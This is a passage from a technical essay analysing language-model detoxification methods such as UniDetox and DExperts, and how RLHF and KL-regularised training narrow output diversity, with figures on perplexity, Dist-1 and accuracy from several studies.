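UniDetox has much better perplexity than DExperts, but DExperts does better in every other column, including toxicity, even though Lu and colleagues write that UniDetox detoxified Falcon best. The near-tripling of perplexity under DExperts still matters, since its text may well be less coherent. Its text was also somewhat less varied. Dist-3, the equivalent of Dist-1 for three-word sequences, fell from 0.46 to 0.39 under DExperts and to 0.25 under UniDetox.

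Perplexity also limited how hard these competitors could push. Lu and colleagues tuned each of them to the lowest toxicity it could reach with a perplexity no more than 10% above UniDetox's, taking the worse of UniDetox's two learning rates. On Falcon this meant a ceiling of about 34.8. There was no corresponding floor for diversity, so a method could lose any amount of variety without penalty but had to stop once its text became too surprising to LLaMA2-7B. (They may not have applied the rule consistently. On OPT it implies a ceiling of about 18.2, yet the result they report for DExperts is 28.19.)

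### Which ingredient narrowed the output?

At least four possible causes exist: the plausibility filter, the use of text from GPT-2 XL, the learning rate, and the repetition. Lu and colleagues didn't try to separate them, so what follows is inference from experiments they ran for other reasons. In one, they fine-tuned the models on text sampled directly from GPT-2 XL, with no toxic copy and apparently no filter. In another, they loosened the filter to $\alpha = 0.05$. Each cell below gives perplexity, Dist-1 and MMLU accuracy, in that order.

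| Training text | Learning rate | Passes | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17.30 / 0.25 / 34.4% | 10.69 / 0.26 / 39.3% | 8.56 / 0.26 / 41.7% |
| Plain samples | Lower | 25 | 21.37 / 0.23 / 34.2% | 17.15 / 0.22 / 34.5% | 8.37 / 0.24 / 37.8% |
| UniDetox, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | Lower | 25 | Unreliable | 14.87 / 0.27 / 36.2% | 10.33 / 0.26 / 38.6% |
| UniDetox, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | Lower | 62 | 16.57 / 0.23 / 34.1% | 31.61 / 0.22 / 33.6% | 9.04 / 0.24 / 37.3% |
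| UniDetox, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | Higher | 37 | 10.62 / 0.17 / 30.2% | 7.85 / 0.14 / 34.0% | 7.70 / 0.16 / 36.3% |

One cell has no figures because the published rows for OPT and GPT-2 XL at $\alpha = 0.05$ are identical except for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Both rows list a toxicity probability of 0.62, which would be a fall from 0.78 for OPT but a rise from 0.53 for GPT-2 XL. So the figures are probably OPT's, but they are too doubtful to use.

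The learning rate made the clearest difference. With the same kind of text, raising the rate lowered Dist-1 from 0.22–0.24 to 0.14–0.17 and brought perplexity below its starting value in all three models. The higher-rate runs had fewer steps, but each step was five times as large, so the weights could move about three times as far in total.

Repetition alone can't be the explanation, since 62 passes at the lower rate had much less effect than 37 at the higher. It could still matter a great deal when combined with the higher rate, because a model that takes large steps through the same 640 texts dozens of times could easily memorize their phrasing. No run tested this by using the higher rate with a larger set of texts.

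The filter seems less likely to have caused the loss of variety than its description suggests. At the lower learning rate, plain samples and strictly filtered text left Dist-1 at the same value in each of the three models. Falcon and LLaMA2 lost no Dist-1 with the looser filter, but those runs also had 25 passes instead of 62, so comparing the two values of $\alpha$ doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The plain samples also had 25 passes at the same rate, and they reduced variety more than the loosely filtered text did. If removing unlikely tokens were the main problem, the plain samples should have reduced variety the least. A run with plain samples at the higher learning rate would settle the question, but it is missing.

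With plain samples at the lower rate, Falcon lost 4.8 points of accuracy and LLaMA2 lost 4.0, which is most of what they lost at the higher rate, although Dist-1 had barely moved. GPT-2 XL, the only model trained on its own text, lost just 0.7 points at the higher rate. It started at 32%, so it had less to lose, but the contrast suggests that learning from a weaker model's text caused much of the other models' loss. OPT doesn't fit, because it lost accuracy only at the higher rate. Perplexity, diversity and accuracy all fell in these models, but probably not all for the same reason.

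### When the same texts raised perplexity

At the lower learning rate, Falcon's perplexity nearly tripled, from 10.69 to 31.61, while its diversity and accuracy both fell. Lu and colleagues don't explain why. Perplexity combines the text's entropy with its divergence from LLaMA2-7B's distribution. The lower Dist-1 doesn't suggest that entropy rose, so the text most likely moved far from that distribution.

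The chat version of LLaMA2-7B, which has had post-training, started with a perplexity of only 3.77. UniDetox at the higher rate nearly doubled it to 7.21, while Dist-1 fell from 0.23 to 0.14 and accuracy from 43.4% to 36.3%. The base version's perplexity had fallen from 8.56 to 7.70, with a final Dist-1 of 0.16 and an accuracy of 36.3%. The two models ended up with almost the same perplexity, diversity and accuracy. But judged by the change in perplexity, the base model improved and the chat model was seriously damaged, because the chat model's perplexity was much lower to begin with.

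At the lower rate, the chat model did worse still. Perplexity reached 14.57, accuracy dropped to 34.6%, and toxicity probability rose from 0.39 to 0.44.

### What later studies found

Two groups have since retested UniDetox, and both report diversity next to perplexity. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used the same four base models:

| UniDetox retested | Perplexity | Dist-1 | MMLU accuracy |
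|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17.53 → 11.30 | 0.26 → 0.20 | 31.8% → 31.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 16.67 → 10.94 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 34.1% → 30.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 10.72 → 10.74 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 39.3% → 34.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.46 → 7.04 | 0.25 → 0.18 | 40.9% → 38.7% |

Diversity fell in all four models, and perplexity fell in three. Falcon, again the exception, had no change in perplexity, although its Dist-1 fell by more than a third. These results may not be fully independent of Lu and colleagues' work, because some of the DExperts figures are identical to theirs, but the UniDetox figures are new.

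Shao and colleagues also tested their own method, in which a language model rewrites hate speech politely and other models train on the result. The rewriting uses contrastive decoding without a plausibility filter. The trained models lost even more diversity than UniDetox's, and their perplexity rose. Falcon's Dist-1, for example, fell to 0.15 while its perplexity rose to 24.96. Shao and colleagues warn that strong detoxification may narrow a model's output and make it more "template-like", so they don't take higher perplexity as a sign of greater variety.

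In a simpler version of the method, a model was told to rewrite the hate speech without contrastive decoding, and GPT-2 XL was then fine-tuned on the rewritten text. Perplexity fell from 17.53 to 15.82 and Dist-1 from 0.26 to 0.20, so both can fall without a plausibility filter.

A model's output can also become less varied when its training text is nearly as varied as the original. In the corpus from the full method, Dist-1 was 0.045, against 0.051 in the original hate speech, and the scores for two- and three-word sequences were slightly higher than the original's. Fine-tuning on this corpus still cut the Dist-1 of GPT-2 XL's output from 0.26 to 0.16. (The corpus scores are lower than the others because they cover a whole corpus instead of 25 short texts.)

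The other retest found a much smaller effect. *From Chaos to Cure* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied UniDetox to GPT-2 XL and used prompts from a different collection, RealToxicityPrompts. Perplexity fell from 32.56 to 31.83 and Dist-1 from 0.578 to 0.565. On the most toxic prompts, both fell further, perplexity from 67.90 to 63.34 and Dist-1 from 0.689 to 0.631. Of the ten earlier methods the paper compared, only UniDetox lowered perplexity.

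Shang and colleagues' own method combines a small model that corrects toxic answers with a sampling cutoff that removes tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top token. This is the same plausibility constraint, applied to the final output instead of the training text. GPT-2 XL's perplexity fell to 26.21 and Dist-1 stayed at 0.579. Without the cutoff, both were worse, at 29.05 and 0.563. The cutoff can increase variety because it replaces their standard method, nucleus sampling, which is also a filter. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps 900 of them, while the relative cutoff keeps them all. So whether a plausibility filter narrows a model's output depends on what it replaces.

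Some detoxification studies use held-out perplexity instead. In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Klein and Nabi (2024) trained models to separate polite and toxic paraphrases of the same sentence by their perplexity. In Mistral-7B, toxicity fell from 33.1% to 4.3%, while held-out perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 7.20 to 7.27 and Dist-1, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.32 to 0.30. In the instruction-tuned version, Dist-1 halved from 0.18 to 0.09. Klein and Nabi describe diversity as largely unaffected, which is fair for the base model but hard to accept for the instruction-tuned one. They give no held-out perplexity for the instruction-tuned model, so it is unclear whether that measure would have revealed the loss.

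Klein and Nabi also trained a model on the polite paraphrases alone, with the usual aim of making them more probable. Toxicity nearly doubled, from 33.1% to 65.1%, because the model began copying its toxic prompts. Clean training text alone is evidently not enough to detoxify a model.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) checks language ability with held-out perplexity and with the overlap between the model's words and the true continuation. Neither measure compares a model's answers with one another, so a loss of variety could go unnoticed.

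### The case for training on likely text

There are still good reasons to prefer training text that a model already finds likely, and two recent studies present evidence for this.

*ThinkSafe* has reasoning models write their own safety training data. For each harmful request, a frozen copy of the model is also instructed to refuse, and a separate safety classifier discards any unsafe answers. The theoretical argument for this uses KL divergence from the original model. If the classifier accepts a share $a$ of the model's ordinary answers, training on those answers with their relative probabilities unchanged gives a target with a divergence of $\log(1/a)$, the smallest possible for any target limited to acceptable answers. Answers from another model generally add further divergence. The instruction to refuse also adds some, because it changes which safe answers are common.

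Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and its average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. By contrast, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data from a model of similar size but a different family. UniDetox similarly trained three models on text from a smaller one, GPT-2 XL, which may be why their accuracy fell.

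However, lower perplexity of the training data did not always go with better reasoning. For Qwen3-1.7B, data the model generated itself had a perplexity of 1.55, while STAR-1, a data set from a larger teacher, had 7.35. Reasoning accuracy was 64.4% after training on the model's own data and 65.0% after training on STAR-1, though the model's own data made it considerably safer. *ThinkSafe* reports no measure of output diversity. The divergence it minimizes grows very slowly when a model stops giving whole classes of answer, so a small value would not guarantee that the model's answers stayed varied.

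*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* examines how well safety training lasts when a model later trains on harmless data. Many models refuse with a stock phrase. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same few words, whereas the most common opening for ordinary requests accounted for about 1% of answers. Before any safety training, the base models gave stock refusals low probability. Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 38.4 on training answers that used them, against 3.6 on training answers that explained naturally why a request is harmful. The natural explanations were also more varied. Text can therefore be both likely and varied, provided that each answer responds to its own prompt.

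The effect of the natural explanations also lasted better. After further training on 10,000 ordinary examples, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 79.8% of test requests if it had learned stock refusals, and to 60.6% if it had learned the explanations. One possible reason is that surprising text produces larger gradients. On a matched set of four prompts, the gradient from a stock refusal was eight times as large as that from a natural answer.

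Within each of three settings, lower training-set perplexity correlated with better retention (0.49 to 0.67). The correlation dropped to 0.28 when all the settings were pooled, and reducing perplexity below about 3 brought little further benefit. Perplexity can also be misleading. One variant put unsafe text before the stock refusal, which lowered perplexity to 3.6, the same as for the natural explanations. After the further training, that model still gave harmful answers to 82.0% of requests.

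## Can a model write more predictably and predict people worse?

The same training can lower a model's self-perplexity and raise its held-out perplexity. This happened to the invented model with four outputs, and it happens to real models after RLHF. Held-out perplexity can therefore reveal some damage that improves the other two measurements. But the number depends on which human text the researcher picks, and whether it rose or fell depends on which earlier model the researcher compares it with.

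### Llama 2 and OLMo before and after RLHF

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions. They measured held-out perplexity on nine text collections. Three contained typical pretraining material (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two contained news stories and papers published after the models were released, one contained instructions with answers, and three contained conversations with chat assistants.

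The RLHF models had higher perplexity on all nine collections. Unsurprisingly, a chat model predicts Wikipedia less well than a model trained only to predict such text. The result on conversations is more striking, because two of those collections came from Anthropic's own work on preference training. A model can evidently get better at chatting while getting worse at predicting the text of a chat.

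Overconfidence can't fully explain why the chat versions of Llama 2 predict text worse than the base models. Perplexity penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a model that put too much probability on its top choice would score worse even if it ranked the possible next words as well as before. Raising the temperature would then repair most of the damage. But temperature doesn't change the ranking, and Li and colleagues found that the chat models' rankings were worse too. They had each model supply the last word of a story passage and counted how many wrong tokens it ranked above the right one. The average was 7.62 for Llama 2 7B and 9.99 for its chat version. For the 70B models, the figures were 6.18 and 8.64.

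The old ability may also survive in the weights, so that a little training would bring it back. Li and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on training text from the same collections, and the RLHF models still did worse. They conclude only that the ability is not trivial to recover. Longer training might close the gap.

### Certainty and anchor spans

On their own writing, the RLHF models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models' average was well below 0.7, both on human text and on their own writing. The RLHF models also had lower perplexity on their own writing than the base models had on theirs.

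This certainty did not extend to human text. Li and colleagues counted the possible next tokens that each model gave a probability above one in a hundred million. RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than base models on their own text, but slightly more on human text.

Lower diversity is an obvious possible explanation, so Li and colleagues tried to hold it constant. They collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and tightened the base models' nucleus sampling until the base and RLHF models used a similar share of distinct phrases. For Llama 2 70B, they set the threshold to 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the RLHF model. At these settings, 49% of the base model's four-token sequences were distinct, compared with 44% of the RLHF model's. At a threshold of 0.9, the base model's share would have been 81%.

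Even after this adjustment, the RLHF model's answers to the same prompt shared long passages. On average, the most frequent ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of the 100 answers, and about a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. To see where the shared passages fell, Li and colleagues lined up the answers with MAFFT, a program biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that occur at the same point in at least a fifth of the answers.

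When the prompt asked how Python differs from JavaScript, nearly all the RLHF answers contained the same anchor spans in the same order, as if following one outline. On a question about gene editing, the base model's answers had no anchor spans. RLHF answers overlapped most near the beginning and the end. Two models can therefore look about equally varied by a count of distinct phrases, even when one of them used the same outline for a hundred answers.

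Li and colleagues suggest that anchor spans help a model plan, because a long answer is easier to keep coherent if the model can foresee what it will write later. They also argue that any model trained to act, whatever the method, will lose some ability to predict arbitrary text. The experiments show that anchor spans exist but don't directly test whether they help with planning, since nobody removed them to see whether the answers became less coherent.

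### Newer models

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) made both measurements on newer models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They had each model continue passages from Wikipedia, short stories and programming solutions, then compared the entropy per token of what it wrote with the log of its held-out perplexity on the real continuations. The two values would be equal for a model that matched human text exactly.

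Base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text went on. This is probably because a model occasionally samples an odd token and has to continue from it, which makes its later predictions less certain. Some reduction in entropy therefore corrects a flaw. Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model to follow requests, reduced entropy but raised held-out perplexity, as did lowering the temperature. In the largest models, instruction tuning overcorrected, leaving entropy below the value for human text. Larger Qwen2.5 models changed more than smaller ones, but that pattern didn't hold in every model family.

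Cao and colleagues also prove that a model's excess entropy can be removed without raising held-out perplexity, provided that something can predict how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each candidate token. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position. It also stops once the entropy matches that of human text, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' claim about models with lower entropy than that. Still, the proof means that making a base model more coherent need not make it worse at predicting people.

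A chat model's perplexity can be much lower on its own text than on human text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) gave chat models questions that people had also answered. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other models of similar size, and 7.04 on the human answers. The medians for the 70B version were 1.21, 2.11 and 5.44. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.7, which accounts for some of the gap, and the study had no base model for comparison.

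### Groups that an average can hide

Held-out perplexity can stay almost constant while a model gets much worse at predicting particular groups of people. Two 2021 studies examined this in detoxified models.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. They then reported log perplexity separately for documents with different toxicity scores:

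| Test documents | Unfiltered training | Strictest filter | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.1) | 2.30 | 2.47 | +19% |
| Most toxic (score 0.5 or above) | 2.62 | 3.52 | +146% |

A detoxified model should predict toxic text less well, but this barely changes its average log perplexity on C4. Only about 0.6% of C4 documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or above, so if they are of ordinary length, a rise of 0.9 in their log perplexity adds about 0.005 to the average.

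The same arithmetic applies to people whose writing is rare in the test set. Documents in African American English make up 0.07% of C4. If perplexity on all of them doubled, overall perplexity would rise by about 0.05%. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised perplexity more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in what they call White-aligned English. It also raised perplexity more for sentences about actresses than for sentences about actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both almost equally well (log perplexity 3.414 and 3.412). Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest log perplexity of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it.

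*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports larger gaps in versions of GPT-2 detoxified by other methods. One of these methods, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations while it runs. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on nontoxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on nontoxic tweets that mention minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

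Another method, GeDi, combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model. Xu and colleagues tested it on pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on their counterparts. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Some of the overall increase in perplexity probably came from training on website comments and testing on tweets, but that doesn't explain why the gap between the dialects grew so much.

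Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the data these methods use to learn what counts as toxic. Annotators who don't know African American English often mislabel it as toxic, and many hateful comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the dialect or the mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity. Crowdworkers who compared continuations also rated the detoxified models worse on prompts in African American English, especially for staying on topic.

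Breaking the average down by group still won't catch everything. Some systems leave the model alone and filter its output, drawing several answers and discarding those that a classifier dislikes. Suppose the filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Each text then keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original probability, so for a text of $n$ tokens

$$\text{rise in log perplexity} \le \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

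A filter that rejects 99% of texts about actresses and accepts everything else would raise log perplexity on a 100-token text about an actress by at most 0.046, so perplexity would rise by less than 5%. Welbl and colleagues, who derived this limit, conclude that a large gap between groups is evidence of bias, but that a model can still be biased when the gap is small.

In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) found that DExperts reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's output more than the other methods they compared, but increased the bias in how that output portrayed different social groups.

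### Training on text that models wrote

Many developers now train models on text from other models, as UniDetox does. A finite sample of a model's text leaves out some of its rarer outputs. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand samples, and if it doesn't appear, training on those samples does nothing to preserve it.

According to Schaffelder and Gatt's summary, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models fine-tuned repeatedly on their own output gradually lost the ability to predict human text. Schaffelder and Gatt ran a single round of fine-tuning on two Llama 3.1 chat models, using about 13,500 questions with answers from the model itself, from a mix of four models of similar size, or from people. They then measured held-out perplexity on human answers to other questions.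 They also measured generated-text perplexity by using the original Llama model to score the text that each fine-tuned version wrote.

| Source of the training answers | 8B, human text | 8B, generated text | 70B, human text | 70B, generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 1.30 | 5.94 | 1.20 |
| The model itself | 11.04 | 1.26 | 5.86 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 6.88 | 1.38 | 4.42 | 1.26 |
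| People | 4.34 | 2.68 | 3.68 | 2.41 |

For the 8B model, generated-text perplexity and held-out perplexity rank the four rows in exactly opposite orders. Training on its own answers gave it the best generated-text perplexity and the worst held-out perplexity. The orders were nearly opposite for the 70B model too, except that training on its own answers made no significant difference to how well it predicted people. Mixing answers from four models lowered held-out perplexity at both sizes.

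These averages exclude outliers, which makes a large difference. On the human answers in the training set, the 8B model's median perplexity was 7.04, but the mean with outliers included was 533,142, because a few answers had perplexities in the millions or billions.

Judged by held-out perplexity alone, the bottom row would look like a success. Some of the improvement came from training and testing on human answers from the same collection. The 8B model trained on human answers had the best held-out perplexity of the 8B versions, but it became much less safe. It gave seriously harmful responses to 47% of harmful requests, up from 1.25% before fine-tuning. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the quality of its responses to those requests at 2.79 out of 5, down from 4.95. One response repeated itself, listing 52 nearly identical tips for stealing from an office.

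### When held-out perplexity falls

Held-out perplexity can also improve after training that has little to do with the test text. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 1,000 harmless questions and answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the examples and translated them into eight other languages. After one pass through the data, perplexity fell on WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. Safety improved in some cases and worsened in others. Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 65.5% after fine-tuning on the English version.

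This seems to conflict with the results on RLHF, but the starting points differ. Li and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, while Hawkins and colleagues started from chat models, whose post-training had probably already raised their perplexity on ordinary prose. Further training can reverse some of that increase. In an invented example, a base model has a perplexity of 8 on Wikipedia, its chat version 12, and a fine-tuned copy of the chat version 10. Fine-tuning lowered the chat model's perplexity by 17%, but it is still 25% higher than the base model's.

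A chat model's perplexity on Wikipedia can improve just because the model becomes less certain, even if it learns nothing new about Wikipedia. Suppose people continue a sentence with one word 60% of the time and another 40%. A chat model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 2.68. If fine-tuning on an unrelated task softens these to 0.75 and 0.25, perplexity falls to 2.07, close to the minimum of 1.96. Chat models tend to be overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but raised a standard measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 13.1%.

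An experiment with random numbers fits this explanation well. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 post-trained models to draw numbers from distributions named in the prompt. The target answers contained only numbers. In one version of the method, perplexity on human text from many sources stayed level or fell in 11 of the 12 models. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 13.40 to 12.52. That model's output also became more varied, with the share of distinct answers rising from 12% to 28% when prompts asked for a random city, animal or the like. However, its score on a set of general ability tests fell from 0.619 to 0.584.

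GPT-OSS-20B started with the highest perplexity on the human text, at 104. A second version of the training lowered this to 70, but the model's ability score also fell, from 0.463 to 0.389. Baldelli and colleagues take the lower perplexities as evidence that their training didn't merely flatten the models' probabilities. But some flattening would lower an overconfident model's perplexity, so the result doesn't rule this out. A fairer test would find the temperature at which the original model best predicts the human text, then check whether the fine-tuned model beats that result.

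The language of the test text matters too. Hawkins and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in each fine-tuning language. Fine-tuning in Irish lowered perplexity on Irish articles for the Gemma and Qwen models but raised it for the Llama models. The Irish training data were poor (reviewers marked 17% of a sample of the translations inaccurate), but all the models trained on the same data. Perplexity on the English articles alone would not have shown a problem in any of the three families.

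## Why does preference training narrow a model's output?

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into near-certainty in the model. Some of the certainty Li and colleagues found in RLHF models would appear even if the training worked perfectly, because the quantity RLHF maximizes is often highest for a model that gives only a few different answers.

### The objective and its optimum

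RLHF usually has three steps. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model then learns to score answers in a way that predicts those comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this step.

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives the answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability for the same answer, and $r(y)$ the reward. RLHF maximizes

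$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best model would always give the single answer with the highest reward. Like generated-text perplexity, the average reward takes no account of whether the answers differ from one another.

To find the optimum with the penalty, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

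$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

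The first term is constant, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons, but it has the same optimum.

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the constant $Z$ cancels too:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

### Small differences in reward

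Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the log ratio after training is 1, so the better answer is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the log ratio is 5 and the better answer is about 148 times as likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common setting, which would make the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely.

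They conclude that mode collapse isn't necessarily a sign of poor training. Even with unlimited computing power, good data and a perfect optimizer, the model would collapse, because the optimum itself is concentrated on a few outputs.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$. A difference in the reference model's probabilities can also offset a difference in reward, but the two differences cancel exactly at only one value of $\beta$. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model made the lower-scoring one 6.7 times as likely. The formula predicts equal probabilities at a $\beta$ of about 0.13. As predicted, the lower-scoring answer was more likely in the simulated model at a $\beta$ of 0.15, and the higher-scoring one was more likely at 0.10.

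### Equal rewards

When two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is common in training on mathematics, where every right answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. Suppose the reference model gives one right answer a probability of 0.45, another right answer 0.05, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5. At a low $\beta$, the probability of the wrong answers falls to nearly zero, and the right answers rise to about 0.9 and 0.1, which is still a ratio of 9 to 1.

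GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They repeated this with different values of $\beta$ and different random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which it had already favoured before this training.

This is more collapse than the formula predicts. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s. The few runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain with the formula, because equal rewards can't reverse the reference model's preference. The training process must itself have caused some of the narrowing.

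GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), changes the rewards so that the optimum is more varied. It picks a threshold for a good answer and finds the good answer $z$ that the reference model considers most likely. Every good answer $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the rarer right answer in the example above gets a bonus of $0.1 \times \log 9$, or 0.22, and both right answers become equally likely. In the number task, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often.

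They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts, using a reward model to score its answers. The comparison methods, GRPO and RLOO, are reinforcement learning algorithms that sample several answers to each prompt and make the model more likely to produce those that score above the others.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Reward from a second model | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
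|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Every method, including MARA, increased lexical diversity and reduced semantic diversity. MARA with the reversed penalty gave the most distinct kinds of answer, but with the usual penalty its advantage over GRPO was smaller than the standard error. So MARA worked much better on a task with two known answers than on open-ended questions. It also relies heavily on the reward, because every answer above the threshold becomes equally likely, however odd its wording.

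### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

Some researchers think the output narrows because RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which has a reputation for "mode seeking", or settling on one peak of a distribution and ignoring the others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse of methods like GRPO to this behaviour and proposes an approximation of the forward KL instead. On a set of hard text problems, that method reached a quality score of 43.9%, against 40.1% for GRPO. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) also argues that a different divergence preserves variety, and reports improvements on mathematics and database queries.

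GX-Chen and colleagues reply to the general intuition that it comes from fitting very simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks in either direction. What matters is the optimum, and reversing the KL penalty gives a different one:

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. They show that this optimum can be concentrated too, and that equal rewards still leave the reference ratio unchanged.

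But the direction can make an enormous difference to the degree of concentration. If the answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 are the only two possible, and equally likely under the reference model, the two formulas give these ratios:

| $\beta$ | Usual KL penalty | Reversed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.001 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

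Someone who samples a thousand answers will probably see the second answer if the odds against it are 200 to 1, but nobody will ever see it if they are $10^{43}$ to 1.

Another option is to keep the usual penalty and change the reference model. *SAGE* reshapes the reference distribution where several continuations look plausible, so that training favours the less common ones.

### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

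In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute the narrowing to the other half of the objective, the average reward. Their explanation is about the path training takes, so it could account for the extra narrowing in the number task.

They consider a simplified model that chooses directly among final answers. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of answer $i$, and let its advantage $a_i$ be its reward minus the current average reward. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the log ratio between two answers changes at the rate

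$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

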